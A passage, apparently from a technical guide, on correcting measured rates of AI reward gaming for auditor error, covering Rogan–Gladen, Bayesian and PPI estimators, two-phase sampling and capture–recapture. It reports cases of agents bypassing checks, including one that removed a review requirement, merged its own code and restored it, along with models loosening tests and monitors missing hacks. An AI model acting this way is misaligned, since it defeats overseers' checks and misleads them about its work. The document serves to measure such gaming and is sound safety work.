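A stricter threshold reduces p, which lowers the standard error of the corrected rate, but it also reduces sensitivity, which raises that error. The following table shows the standard error for 10,000 outputs when the team knows the auditor's error rates exactly. It assumes that the scores of gamed and honest outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, with the distance between them set to match the running example.

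| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Standard error at a true rate of 2% | Standard error at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 0.41 points | 0.56 points |
| 5% | 80% | 0.33 points | 0.53 points |
| 2% | 67% | 0.28 points | 0.55 points |
| 1% | 56% | 0.26 points | 0.59 points |
| 0.1% | 27% | 0.29 points | 0.84 points |

When 2% of outputs are gamed, a threshold that misses 44% of the gaming gives a better estimate than one that misses 20%. The improvement is as large as that from auditing 60% more outputs. When 20% of outputs are gamed, the threshold that misses less gaming is better. The best threshold depends on the rate the team is trying to estimate, so Patrone and Kearsley suggest starting from a guess, estimating the rate and then adjusting the threshold.

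*Classification Under Uncertainty* (2020) shows that the best rule for labelling individual cases is different, though it also depends on how common those cases are. With the bell curves above and a true gaming rate of 2%, the team would make the fewest wrong verdicts at a false-alarm rate of about 0.25%, where it would catch only 37% of gamed outputs.

*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) reviews simpler rules for choosing a threshold when estimating proportions from a classifier. MAX picks the threshold with the highest Youden's J. For this auditor, that gives a false-alarm rate of 11% and, at a true rate of 2%, a standard error of 0.42 percentage points, so MAX is a poor choice when gaming is rare. T50 picks the threshold that catches half of the positives, and here it comes very close to the minimum standard error. Median Sweep calculates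 a corrected rate at every threshold where J exceeds 0.25 and takes the median, so the result doesn't depend on a single threshold.

Strict thresholds make the estimate depend on the most blatant gaming. If natural gaming scores half a standard deviation lower than the seeds, a true rate of 2% is estimated as 1.6% at the 5% threshold and 1.3% at the 1% threshold. The team may also have few thresholds to choose from. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, and if nearly every score is 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 3 to 7 barely changes which outputs are flagged.

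The team should measure specificity on honest outputs that it did not use to choose the threshold. *Detection of neutralising antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 to determine population exposure* set its threshold at the highest value among 100 negative samples, which guaranteed a measured specificity of 100%. A new negative sample has about a 1% chance of exceeding the highest of 100 earlier ones. The study's interval allows for this by extending down to 98.1%, but a team that entered 100% into the correction would count the resulting false alarms as gaming.

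## Correcting the measured rate and giving it an interval

The correction in the last section comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its numerator removes the floor of false alarms, 1 − Sp, from the apparent rate, and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 then reverses the shrinkage:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen held that a procedure counts as a test only if it flags true cases more often than false ones. Edwards and colleagues point out that the algebra also works for a procedure that does the opposite, as long as someone has measured its error rates.

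The calibration set can contain any mix of gamed and honest outputs, because the estimator uses the error rate within each group. Some other corrections depend on the mix. Suppose the calibration set has 200 seeds and 500 honest outputs, and the auditor flags 160 of the seeds and 25 of the honest outputs. Then 160 of 185 flags (86%) are correct, and 40 of 515 cleared outputs (7.8%) are gamed. Applying those shares to the 650 flagged and 9,350 cleared outputs in the audit gives about 1,290 gamed outputs, or 12.9%. This estimate is too high because 29% of the calibration set is gamed, compared with only 2% of the outputs in the audit.

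Lee and colleagues compared several corrections in a simulation where the calibration set and the test set had different shares of correct answers. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased. Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, was biased because it needs labelled outputs that are representative of the audit. The simulation kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, so the result still depends on the transport assumption.

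### Three sources of uncertainty

The corrected rate depends on three measured proportions, and each has its own sampling error. Rogan and Gladen's variance formula adds them up:

Var(π) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m1 ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The first term comes from the n audited outputs, the second from the m0 honest outputs in the calibration set, and the third from the m1 gamed ones. An error in specificity affects only honest outputs, so its term is weighted by (1 − π)², and the sensitivity term is weighted by π². When gaming is rare, the first weight is close to one and the second close to zero. All three terms grow when the auditor is poor at telling gamed outputs from honest ones, because the denominator shrinks.

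Suppose the team in the running example has measured its auditor on 200 seeds, of which it caught 160, and on 500 honest outputs, of which it cleared 475. The three terms in the brackets are then

- 0.0000061 from the audited outputs
- 0.0000912 from the honest calibration outputs
- 0.0000003 from the seeds.

Dividing their sum by 0.75² gives 0.000174, and its square root is the standard error, 1.3 percentage points. The estimate is 2.0% ± 2.6 points at 95% confidence. About 93% of the variance comes from the 500 honest outputs, so even auditing an unlimited number of outputs would only shrink the margin to 2.5 points.

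A team that treated its error rates as exactly known would keep only the first term and report 2.0% ± 0.64 points, a quarter of the correct margin. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) used about a million simulated data sets to test three standard intervals that make this assumption. These intervals should have contained the true rate 95% of the time but did so much less often.

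The specificity term can also contribute most of the variance in medical surveys. In the East African HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as their example, about 80% of the variance comes from estimating specificity on the 32 people without HIV in the validation study, more than from the 225 people in the survey itself.

### The same audit after review

If reviewers check every flag without mistakes, the confirmed rate is 1.6% and the specificity of the whole procedure is 1. The estimate is then the confirmed rate divided by the sensitivity, 1.6% / 0.80 = 2.0%. In the variance formula, the specificity term disappears and the denominator is 0.80² instead of 0.75². The standard error falls to 0.17 points, which gives an interval of 2.0% ± 0.34 points.

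| | Raw flags | Confirmed flags |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Margin at 95% confidence | ± 2.6 points | ± 0.34 points |
| Share of variance from audited outputs | 6% | 83% |
| Share from honest calibration outputs | 93% | none (specificity taken as 1) |
| Share from seeds | 0.3% | 17% |

The margin for confirmed flags is nearly eight times narrower, but it depends on the review removing every false alarm. If the specificity is 0.999, the procedure wrongly confirms one honest output in a thousand, and the estimate becomes (0.016 − 0.001) / (0.80 − 0.001) = 1.88%, which is well within the margin. A specificity of 0.995 would give 1.38%, which is outside it.

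A small error in the specificity matters more when gaming is rarer. A confirmed rate of 0.2% implies a true rate of 0.25% if the specificity is 1, but only 0.13% if it is 0.999.

Testing the reviewers on known false alarms, as the last section suggested, can only partly justify assuming a specificity of 1. If they correctly reject 50 out of 50, they could still plausibly uphold as many as 6% of false alarms in general. Since the auditor wrongly flags 5% of honest outputs, the false-alarm rate of the whole procedure could then be as high as about 0.3%, which would lower the corrected rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. This uncertainty is about as large as the sampling error, and the published interval should reflect both.

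### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

Like the familiar interval for a single proportion, the plain formula breaks down when the auditor makes no mistakes on the honest calibration outputs, because it then treats the specificity as known for certain. An interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014 avoids this, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the steps are:

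1. Add z²/2 flags and z²/2 clears to the audit counts, and recalculate p and n.

2. Add one success and one failure to each half of the calibration set, and recalculate Se, Sp, m1 and m0.

3. Calculate π and its standard error from the adjusted values.

4. Shift π by 2z² × [ π·Se(1 − Se)/m1 − (1 − π)·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 ].

5. Add and subtract z standard errors, and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

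For the raw flags in the running example, the adjusted specificity is 476/502 and the adjusted sensitivity is 161/202. The interval is centred on 1.7% and runs from 0% to 4.4% after its negative part is cut off. The plain formula, with the same cut-off, gives 0% to 4.6%, so the adjustment changes little here.

The interval changes more when the calibration results are perfect. Suppose the team puts 500 honest outputs through both the auditor and the review, and the procedure confirms none of them as gaming. With the confirmed flags above, the plain formula gives an interval of 1.7% to 2.3%. The Lang–Reiczigel interval is wider, at 1.2% to 2.4%, because a false-alarm rate of a few in a thousand could still produce no errors in 500 honest outputs.

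Lee and colleagues tested the corrected interval in a simulation with a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. They used 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items (100 correct and 100 wrong), and repeated the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100%. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy tested. Except at a few accuracies, an interval around the raw score almost never contained it.

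An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to use. If an auditor with those error rates checked 1,000 outputs of which 5% were gamed, the margin would be about 15 percentage points either way. The interval would usually contain 5%, but also zero and most rates anyone might have guessed beforehand.

They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. They estimated how often users preferred each of six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the users' votes as the truth. In each of 100 random splits, they used a tenth of the votes as the calibration set. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, depending on the model. The intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is usually far too imprecise for gaming rates.

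The formulas also assume that every output and every seed is an independent observation. Variants of the same exploit are not independent, so a team that has made many of them can use the bootstrap instead. The team draws a new audit and a new calibration set at random from the originals, with replacement, calculates the corrected rate, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Fiedler, who uses the bootstrap throughout, resamples whatever unit the design treats as independent. For seeds, that would mean drawing each exploit together with all its variants.

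### When direct labelling is more precise

People who could label calibration outputs could instead label a random sample of the audit and count the gamed outputs directly. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of the same number of labels, assuming that people make no mistakes and that the judge can score an unlimited number of outputs. Correcting the judge's score gives a smaller variance than counting directly only if the judge is accurate enough, and the accuracy required is highest when the true rate is near 0% or 100%.

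The auditor in the running example is well short of the accuracy needed to make the correction worth the labels. At a true rate of 2%, correcting its raw flags gives about 4.5 times the variance of direct labelling. With its sensitivity still at 80%, it would need a specificity above roughly 99.1%. The 700 calibration outputs gave a margin of 2.6 points, whereas 700 random outputs labelled by people would give about 1.0 point. This comparison slightly understates the value of the correction, because the team didn't have to find its 200 seeds by reading and can reuse the calibration set.

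None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model responses. When gaming is rare, reviewing the flags is the better choice by this calculation, since it raises the specificity above the necessary level and takes 650 readings.

### Impossible and unstable estimates

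The corrected rate is negative when the apparent rate is below the measured false-alarm rate, and above 100% when the apparent rate exceeds the measured sensitivity. With raw flags and 500 honest calibration outputs, the audit in the running example has about a 7% chance of a negative estimate, even though every assumption holds. If the auditor happens to clear only 465 of the 500, the measured false-alarm rate is 7% and the corrected rate is −0.7%.

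Investigators usually report a negative estimate as zero, which could make readers think the audit found no gaming. The Lang–Reiczigel interval for this unlucky audit runs from 0% to 2.2%, which still contains the true 2%. Publishing the negative estimate with the interval would also let others combine it with later audits. If they averaged many estimates after raising the negative ones to zero, the resulting rate would be too high.

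When a corrected estimate is too far below zero to be due to chance, Flor and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to correct until someone has checked the error rates. They mention an Australian survey of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, which published only uncorrected rates. Correcting for the test's errors would have made the estimates for two age groups negative. The same inaccurate error rates would presumably have affected the other groups' corrected estimates too, even though those would have looked plausible.

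Before correcting the apparent rate, a team can use it to rule out some error rates for the auditor. If the auditor flags 6.5% of 10,000 outputs, its false-alarm rate on those outputs can't be much above 6.5%, because a higher rate would have produced more flags even if the model never gamed its reward.

The correction divides by J, which is Se + Sp − 1, so it becomes unstable as J approaches zero. One of Fiedler's judges had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers. At that value, an error of one percentage point in the apparent rate becomes an error of 11 points in the corrected rate. The 95% interval for J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been no better than chance. Fiedler recommends publishing J with its interval and, when J is low, treating estimates from any correction with more caution.

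Correction can also make an estimate worse when misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. With the calibration sets above, this happens when the true rate is between about 15% and 25%, where the raw flagged share is closer to the truth on average than the corrected rate. This is a weak reason to skip the correction, because a team can only know it is in that range if it has measured the error rates, and an estimate whose interval is valid at any true rate is more useful to readers.

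When two models are compared, one calibration set may not suit both. In Fiedler's simulation, the models' true accuracies differed by 5 points, and J was 0.3 for one of them. When J was 0.6 for the other, correcting both with shared error rates gave a more biased comparison than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Fiedler advises measuring J for each model before sharing a calibration set. If the interval for the difference in J excludes zero, that is a reason not to share, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

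### Error rates measured in another unit

The three proportions in the formula must all refer to the same unit. Suppose an auditor wrongly flags 0.5% of honest turns, and a run counts as flagged if any of its turns is flagged. With 20 turns per run and independent errors, the auditor wrongly flags about 9.5% of honest runs. If 2% of runs are gamed and the auditor catches 85% of them, it flags 11.0% of all runs. Correcting that rate with the per-turn specificity of 99.5% gives a gaming rate of 12.5% instead of 2%. The error is easy to miss because the estimate is positive and the auditor seems excellent.

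The illustrative corrections in *Catching One in Five* also mix units. For a hypothetical judge that flags 10% of turns, the corrected rate ranges from 29% to 56%, depending on which recall figure is used and on the specificity, which nobody had measured and which the paper assumes to be between 95% and 100%.

### A gate that flagged nothing

The same study, published in June 2026, describes an audit where the correction returned nothing. The audit concerns service defects, not reward gaming, but the arithmetic is the same. A language-model agent takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand, and an automatic gate decides whether each conversation passes or fails. The gate passed all 100 generated test conversations, but a person who reviewed them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The study describes problems such as items in the cart that the customer never ordered, and orders that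 the agent failed to place after the customer had confirmed them.

When the apparent rate is zero, the numerator of the estimator is Sp − 1, which is at most zero. The corrected rate is therefore zero or negative for any gate better than chance, however low its sensitivity. The 23 defects don't give a true rate of 23% either, because a conversation can contain several defects and the same defect can recur in many conversations.

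The gate failed because the developers had set it to register a failure only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the output of the language-model judge that was scoring the same conversations for quality. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate passed all 220. Nearly all of the judge's notes about carts and order confirmations came with a low "brand voice" score, because its scoring form had no category for such defects.

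*Catching One in Five* concludes that a flagged rate near zero is almost uninformative. That is right for its gate because the gate's sensitivity is unknown and may itself be zero. If seeds had shown that the gate catches 80% of defective conversations, a zero count would be good evidence that defects were rare, since a defect rate of 5% would leave all 100 conversations unflagged only about 2% of the time. The developers could also have treated the judge's notes as the flags, which gives an apparent rate of 57%, and corrected that rate after measuring how often the notes are wrong.

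### Recomputing a published rate

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, reports a rate that readers can correct for themselves. A judge based on Claude Opus 5 read 4,990 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of people's work with coding agents, and found severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9% of them. Severe monitor evasion means that an agent weakened or bypassed a check on its own work without permission, either flagrantly or with serious consequences. One agent removed a repository's review requirement, merged its own code and then restored the requirement. Only some of these cases are reward gaming, such as loosening a test to make it pass, so 1.9% is not the rate of reward gaming.

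To avoid false alarms, the team ran the judge on 100 random sessions, checked some of those flagged as severe and rewrote the judge's instructions. It also compared the judge's verdicts with hand labels on a small set of transcripts. Later, it had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every severe verdict, and reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed. But the post doesn't give the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Estimates from these checks would have overstated the final version's accuracy anyway, because the team used the checks to improve the judge.

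The table shows the corrected rate under several assumed error rates.

| Assumed specificity | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 98% | −0.1% | −0.1% | −0.2% |

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions, about half of its severe verdicts are false. If it wrongly flags 2%, false alarms alone would account for the whole 1.9%, even though a specificity of 98% would count as very good for most purposes. The negative estimates in the last row are within sampling error of zero.

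The post also contains evidence that the specificity is higher than this. Transluce ran the same judge on 3,671 of its own staff's sessions and found a 0.0% rate of severe monitor evasion. A false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 37 severe verdicts, so the rate on those sessions must have been close to 0.1% or lower. If the false-alarm rate were also 0.1% on SWE-chat, and the judge caught 80% of real cases, the corrected rate would be about 2.3%.

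That assumes the judge errs equally often on both sets of sessions, which is doubtful. Many coding sessions have no review process for the agent to evade, so the judge has nothing to mistake for evasion. The judge found monitor evasion of any severity in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions but only 0.7% of Transluce's own sessions. Honest sessions with detailed review rules may well cause more false alarms than honest sessions without them.

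About 95 of the 4,990 sessions (1.9%) were flagged, and 41 of those came from a single user, whose projects had explicit rules for code review. The usual margin for this rate is 0.4 percentage points, but it assumes that the sessions are independent. With so many cases from one person, a new sample of users could easily give a rate outside that margin. People could find out how many of the flagged sessions are false alarms by reading all 95, which would take about 16 hours at ten minutes each.

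### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian correction treats π, Se and Sp as three unknown quantities and describes what is known about each with a probability distribution. A prior distribution describes what the team believes before seeing the data. The data then turn the priors into a posterior distribution, which covers all three quantities at once. The model for an audit has three lines:

- flagged outputs ~ Binomial(n, Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π))
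- seeds caught ~ Binomial(m1, Se)
- honest outputs cleared ~ Binomial(m0, Sp)

A computer could apply this method by going through millions of combinations of π, Se and Sp, weighting each by its prior probability and how well it predicts the actual counts. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 5% with a gaming rate of 2% predicts all the counts well. So does a false-alarm rate of 6% with a gaming rate of 0.7%, though the calibration data support it a little less. Adding up the weights for each value of π gives the posterior distribution of the gaming rate. No combination includes a negative π, so neither the estimate nor the interval can go below zero.

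The usual starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For the raw flags in the running example, this gives a posterior mean of 2.0% and a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 4.2%. Because π can't be negative, an interval that leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end always excludes zero, so the lower end being above zero isn't evidence that the model has gamed anything.

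A team that has audited similar models may prefer a prior that favours low rates. A Beta(1, 30) distribution, for example, has a mean of about 3% and makes rates above 10% unlikely. With this prior, the posterior mean for the raw flags falls from 2.0% to 1.7%, and the interval becomes 0.1% to 3.9%. For the confirmed flags, the same change moves the estimate by only about 0.01 points. Reporting the result under two or three priors shows readers how much it depends on the data.

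In Gelman and Carpenter's Bayesian reanalysis of the Santa Clara antibody survey, the interval for the infection rate includes zero. The Rogan–Gladen estimate from the survey's original data is between 1.0% and 1.3% for any sensitivity of 80% or more. But a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would account for all 50 positives without any infections, and a test with that rate would produce two or fewer false positives in 401 negative samples about 6% of the time. The Bayesian interval includes zero because the model allows for this possibility.

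Gelman and Carpenter fit a hierarchical model to the studies of the test's specificity rather than pooling them. Each study has its own false-alarm rate, and the model estimates how much those rates vary. Someone auditing coding agents could do the same with honest outputs from several sets of tasks. If the false-alarm rates varied widely, the interval for a new set of tasks would be wider than the one from pooling.

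Flor and colleagues compared the Bayesian and conventional methods. They drew 1,000 combinations of true rate, error rates and sample sizes, and simulated 1,000 data sets from each. The Bayesian method used a uniform prior for the true rate. Its estimates were usually close to the Rogan–Gladen estimates and slightly more accurate overall. Its advantage was clearest in the 4% of data sets where the Rogan–Gladen estimate fell below 0% or above 100%. In those data sets, the Bayesian errors were centred near zero, while the errors of the truncated Rogan–Gladen estimates were skewed. The Bayesian and Lang–Reiczigel intervals both contained the true rate about 95% of the time, and the Bayesian intervals tended to be slightly shorter.

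They conclude that the Bayesian method is preferable, and that the Rogan–Gladen estimate with a Lang–Reiczigel interval is an acceptable alternative. The comparison is less informative for audits of rare gaming than its size suggests, because the simulated true rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. That spread matches the uniform prior exactly, and only about one combination in 20 had a true rate below 5%. When the calibration set is small, the choice of prior also has the most influence at low rates.

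## Estimating the rate when a random subsample is checked, or when no reviewer is reliable

Seeds only cover kinds of gaming somebody has already thought of. A team with a trusted reviewer can avoid this problem by having the reviewer label a random subsample of the audited outputs as gamed or honest. The labelled outputs then contain the model's own gaming in its natural proportions, including kinds nobody had listed, provided the reviewer recognises them. The team no longer needs the transport assumption, because the auditor's errors on the subsample are a random sample of its errors on the whole audit.

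The reviewer's own false alarms still inflate the estimate. With the 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity assumed earlier, the labels would give a rate of about 3.8% when the true rate is 2%, so someone should reread every output labelled gamed.

### Prediction-powered inference

The simplest estimate uses only the reviewer's verdicts. If the reviewer finds 20 gamed outputs in a random sample of 1,000, the estimated rate is 2.0%, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. The auditor's verdicts on all 10,000 outputs might make the estimate more precise.

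*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method, usually called PPI, for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. It uses the trusted labels to measure the average error of the predictions, then adjusts for it. In an audit, this gives

corrected rate = apparent rate − (share of subsample flagged − share of subsample gamed)

In the running example, 20 of the 1,000 labelled outputs are gamed. The auditor flags about 65, 16 correctly and 49 wrongly. Its average error is 6.5% − 2.0% = 4.5 points, so the corrected rate is 6.5% − 4.5% = 2.0%. The team doesn't have to estimate the auditor's sensitivity or specificity.

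This estimate is right on average, but its standard error is 0.76 points, so the team would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the auditor. The noise in the correction comes from outputs where the auditor and the reviewer disagree. The subsample contains about 53 of these (49 false alarms and four misses), compared with 20 gamed outputs. If it happened to contain 60 false alarms instead of 49, the auditor's average error would be 5.6 points and the corrected rate would be 0.9%, even though the reviewer still found 20 gamed outputs.

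*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a tuning parameter, λ, that controls how much the auditor's verdicts count:

corrected rate = share of subsample gamed + λ × (apparent rate − share of subsample flagged)

Setting λ to 0 uses the labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The best value is roughly the share of flagged outputs that are gamed minus the share of cleared outputs that are gamed. In the running example, these shares are 24.6% and 0.4%, and the best λ is about 0.22. Plain PPI counts each extra flag as one gamed output, but an extra flag adds only about a quarter of a gamed output on average. With the 60 false alarms above, PPI++ gives 2.0% + 0.22 × (6.5% − 7.6%), or about 1.8%, with a standard error of 0.40 percentage points.

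### Why the auditor adds so little

An improvement from 0.44 to 0.40 points is equivalent to adding about 200 labels. Even if the auditor checked unlimited outputs, it could reduce the variance of the labels-only estimate by at most 18%. This limit is the squared correlation between the auditor's verdicts and the truth. When gaming is rare, false alarms keep the correlation low because most flags are wrong. Raising the auditor's sensitivity from 80% to 100% would raise the limit only to 28%, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%.

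The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for 10,000 audited outputs and 1,000 random labels. The auditor's sensitivity is 80% throughout.

| Method | True rate 2%, specificity 95% | True rate 2%, specificity 99% | True rate 20%, specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.26 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| PPI | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| PPI++ | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

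A team can use the same reasoning to plan how many labels to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives sample-size formulas that reduce to the ordinary ones when the predictions carry no information. In the running example, a team using PPI++ would need about 830 labels to match the precision of 1,000 labels used without predictions.

A better auditor would save more trusted labels, but there may be a limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number needed by more than half. Teams that audit a frontier model with another model of about the same strength are probably close to that situation.

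### Two results that seem to conflict

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that with binary verdicts, no well-behaved estimator that makes the same assumptions can have lower large-sample variance than optimally tuned PPI++. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen instead, because PPI is biased when the share of positives differs between the calibration set and the audit.

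Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions about the calibration set. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled outputs are a random subset of the outputs under study, and leave other cases to future work. Lee and colleagues assume only that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled outputs as on the outputs under study, and they concede that their estimator can have higher variance.

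A seeded calibration set always breaks the first assumption. In the earlier set of 200 seeds and 500 honest outputs, the auditor flagged 185 outputs, so the share flagged is 2.1 points lower than the share gamed. PPI would add this difference to the apparent rate and give 8.6%. PPI++ would do even worse, giving about 14% if the team tuned λ on the same set, because it relies more on the share of gamed outputs among the labels. The team chose that share, so it contains no information about the model.

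The choice of method therefore depends on how the team got its labels. A team with a seeded set should use Rogan–Gladen and justify the transport assumption, while a team with a random subsample should use PPI++ or the labels alone.

Chen and colleagues should also have included an estimate from the labels alone in that comparison. In one test, they estimated how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using a random tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But there were only 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models, and an ordinary 90% interval from that many labels would be about 24 to 26 points wide. So PPI++ did much better than Rogan–Gladen, but the judges apparently added nothing useful to the labels.

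A random subsample can't be reused across models because, as Fiedler points out, PPI++ needs fresh labels for each model under comparison. Rogan–Gladen can reuse one calibration set, such as a seeded set, if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. In the simulations where shared Rogan–Gladen corrections failed, PPI++ intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage.

Someone who has labels from a random subsample and some outside knowledge of the auditor can combine them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the failure rate together by maximum likelihood, while restricting the error rates to a plausible range. This lowers the variance, especially when labels are scarce, but adds a small bias. In the running example, knowing both error rates exactly would reduce the standard error from 0.40 to 0.26 percentage points,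 but setting the specificity one point too high would raise the estimate to about 3.0%.

### Reading every flag and some of the cleared outputs

The reviewer can spread the 1,000 readings unevenly. In the running example, the reviewer could read all 650 flagged outputs and a random 350 of the 9,350 cleared ones. Statisticians call this kind of design two-phase or double sampling. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) describes its usual form, in which an imperfect classifier labels everything and a perfect one labels a subset.

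To get an unbiased estimate, the team weights each gamed output by the inverse of its probability of being checked. Every flagged output had a probability of 1, so each gamed one counts once. A cleared output had a probability of 350 / 9,350, or 3.7%, so each gamed one counts as 26.7 outputs. If the reviewer finds 160 gamed outputs among the flags and k among the cleared outputs, the estimated rate is

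(160 + 26.7k) / 10,000

The standard error is about 0.35 points, slightly smaller than with PPI++ for the same amount of reading. But only 40 of the 9,350 cleared outputs are gamed, so the reviewer will find about 1.5 of them on average, and the estimate depends heavily on whether the reviewer finds none, one or two. The intervals in the next table are for the share of these 10,000 outputs that are gamed.

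| Gamed outputs found among the 350 | Chance of this result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 1.6% | 1.6–2.6% |
| 1 | 34% | 1.9% | 1.6–3.1% |
| 2 | 26% | 2.1% | 1.7–3.5% |
| 3 | 13% | 2.4% | 1.8–3.9% |

A check that finds no missed gaming is still useful because it limits how much the auditor could have missed. An investigator who gets this result should publish the interval as well as the estimate, since the estimate alone would imply that the auditor misses no gaming.

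The weights also magnify the reviewer's mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly labels 1% of honest outputs as gamed will mislabel three or four of the 350 cleared outputs. Each mistake counts as 26.7 outputs, so together they add about 0.9 percentage points to the estimated rate. Someone else should therefore reread every cleared output that the reviewer labels as gamed before the team applies the weight. Dobi and colleagues describe a similar problem at Pinterest, where the measured rate weights each item by how often people saw it. If labelling errors are more common on widely seen content, error rates measured on an unweighted test set will give the wrong correction.

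METR used a two-stage design in a pilot with OpenAI. It wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. This design suited METR's aim of checking that the classifier's top cases were real. The random sample would have been far too small to estimate a rate, because each case in it represented about 274 queries. Even if all ten had been clean, as many as 26% of the 2,737 queries outside the top 15 could still have contained reward hacking.

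If the auditor gives suspicion scores, the team can also read more of the cleared outputs that scored just below the threshold. Inverse-probability weighting still works when some outputs are more likely to be read than others. Suppose the reviewer reads 200 of the 500 most suspicious cleared outputs and 150 of the other 8,850. Each gamed output found in the first group counts as 2.5, and each one found in the second counts as 59, so finding one in the second group raises the estimated rate by 0.59 percentage points.

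*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the same weights to estimate from a partial audit how training should change to reduce reward hacking. The estimate is unbiased only if every output that passed the check had a known, nonzero chance of being audited, and it is noisy when some of those chances are small. When estimating the rate of gaming, a team that never reads outputs with a suspicion score of zero learns nothing about gaming among them, however it weights the rest.

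### When nobody can be trusted to find the gaming

All of these methods need someone who can recognise gaming reliably. METR warns that it might lose confidence in its own manual reviews. Some hacks are easy to recognise because the model describes its strategy, but recognising others requires knowing the task well and reading the code carefully.

The check that the model is gaming can't substitute for a reliable reviewer. Moya and colleagues prove that a full record of training, with every prompt, response and pass or fail result, looks the same whether or not some of the passing responses are wrong. In one of their experiments, the check covered only the last two digits of an answer. After training, 99.4% of the model's responses passed and 2.2% were correct. Detecting such gaming requires other evidence about correctness, which several imperfect auditors may be able to supply.

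Ecologists use capture–recapture to count animals they can't all see. They catch and mark some, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. The method also works with two auditors in place of the two catches. It still requires someone who can confirm the cases an auditor flags, but nobody has to search the cleared outputs.

METR has published counts that allow such an estimate. It compared two ways of finding reward hacking in RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). One was to inspect unusually high scores, and the other was to have a language-model monitor read the runs. Both methods found the same two real cases, the monitor found two more, and the high-score method found one more. The monitor therefore caught two of the three cases that the high-score method had found. If it catches two-thirds of all cases, the four that it found imply a total of 4 /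 (2/3) = 6. The general formula is

total = (cases found by A × cases found by B) / cases found by both

Here that is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. The two methods found five different cases between them, so about one remains undiscovered.

The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three cases, of which the monitor caught two. The 95% interval for the proportion caught runs from 21% to 94%, which would put the total between five and about 19. METR concluded only that its counts might be significant underestimates.

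Confirming the cases first is essential, and METR did so because both of its methods had very high false-alarm rates. Suppose two auditors with the running example's error rates make independent mistakes. Each flags 650 outputs, and their flags overlap on about 128 gamed outputs and 25 honest ones. Putting the unconfirmed flags into the formula gives an estimate of about 2,770 gamed outputs, when there are really 200.

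### Auditors that miss the same cases

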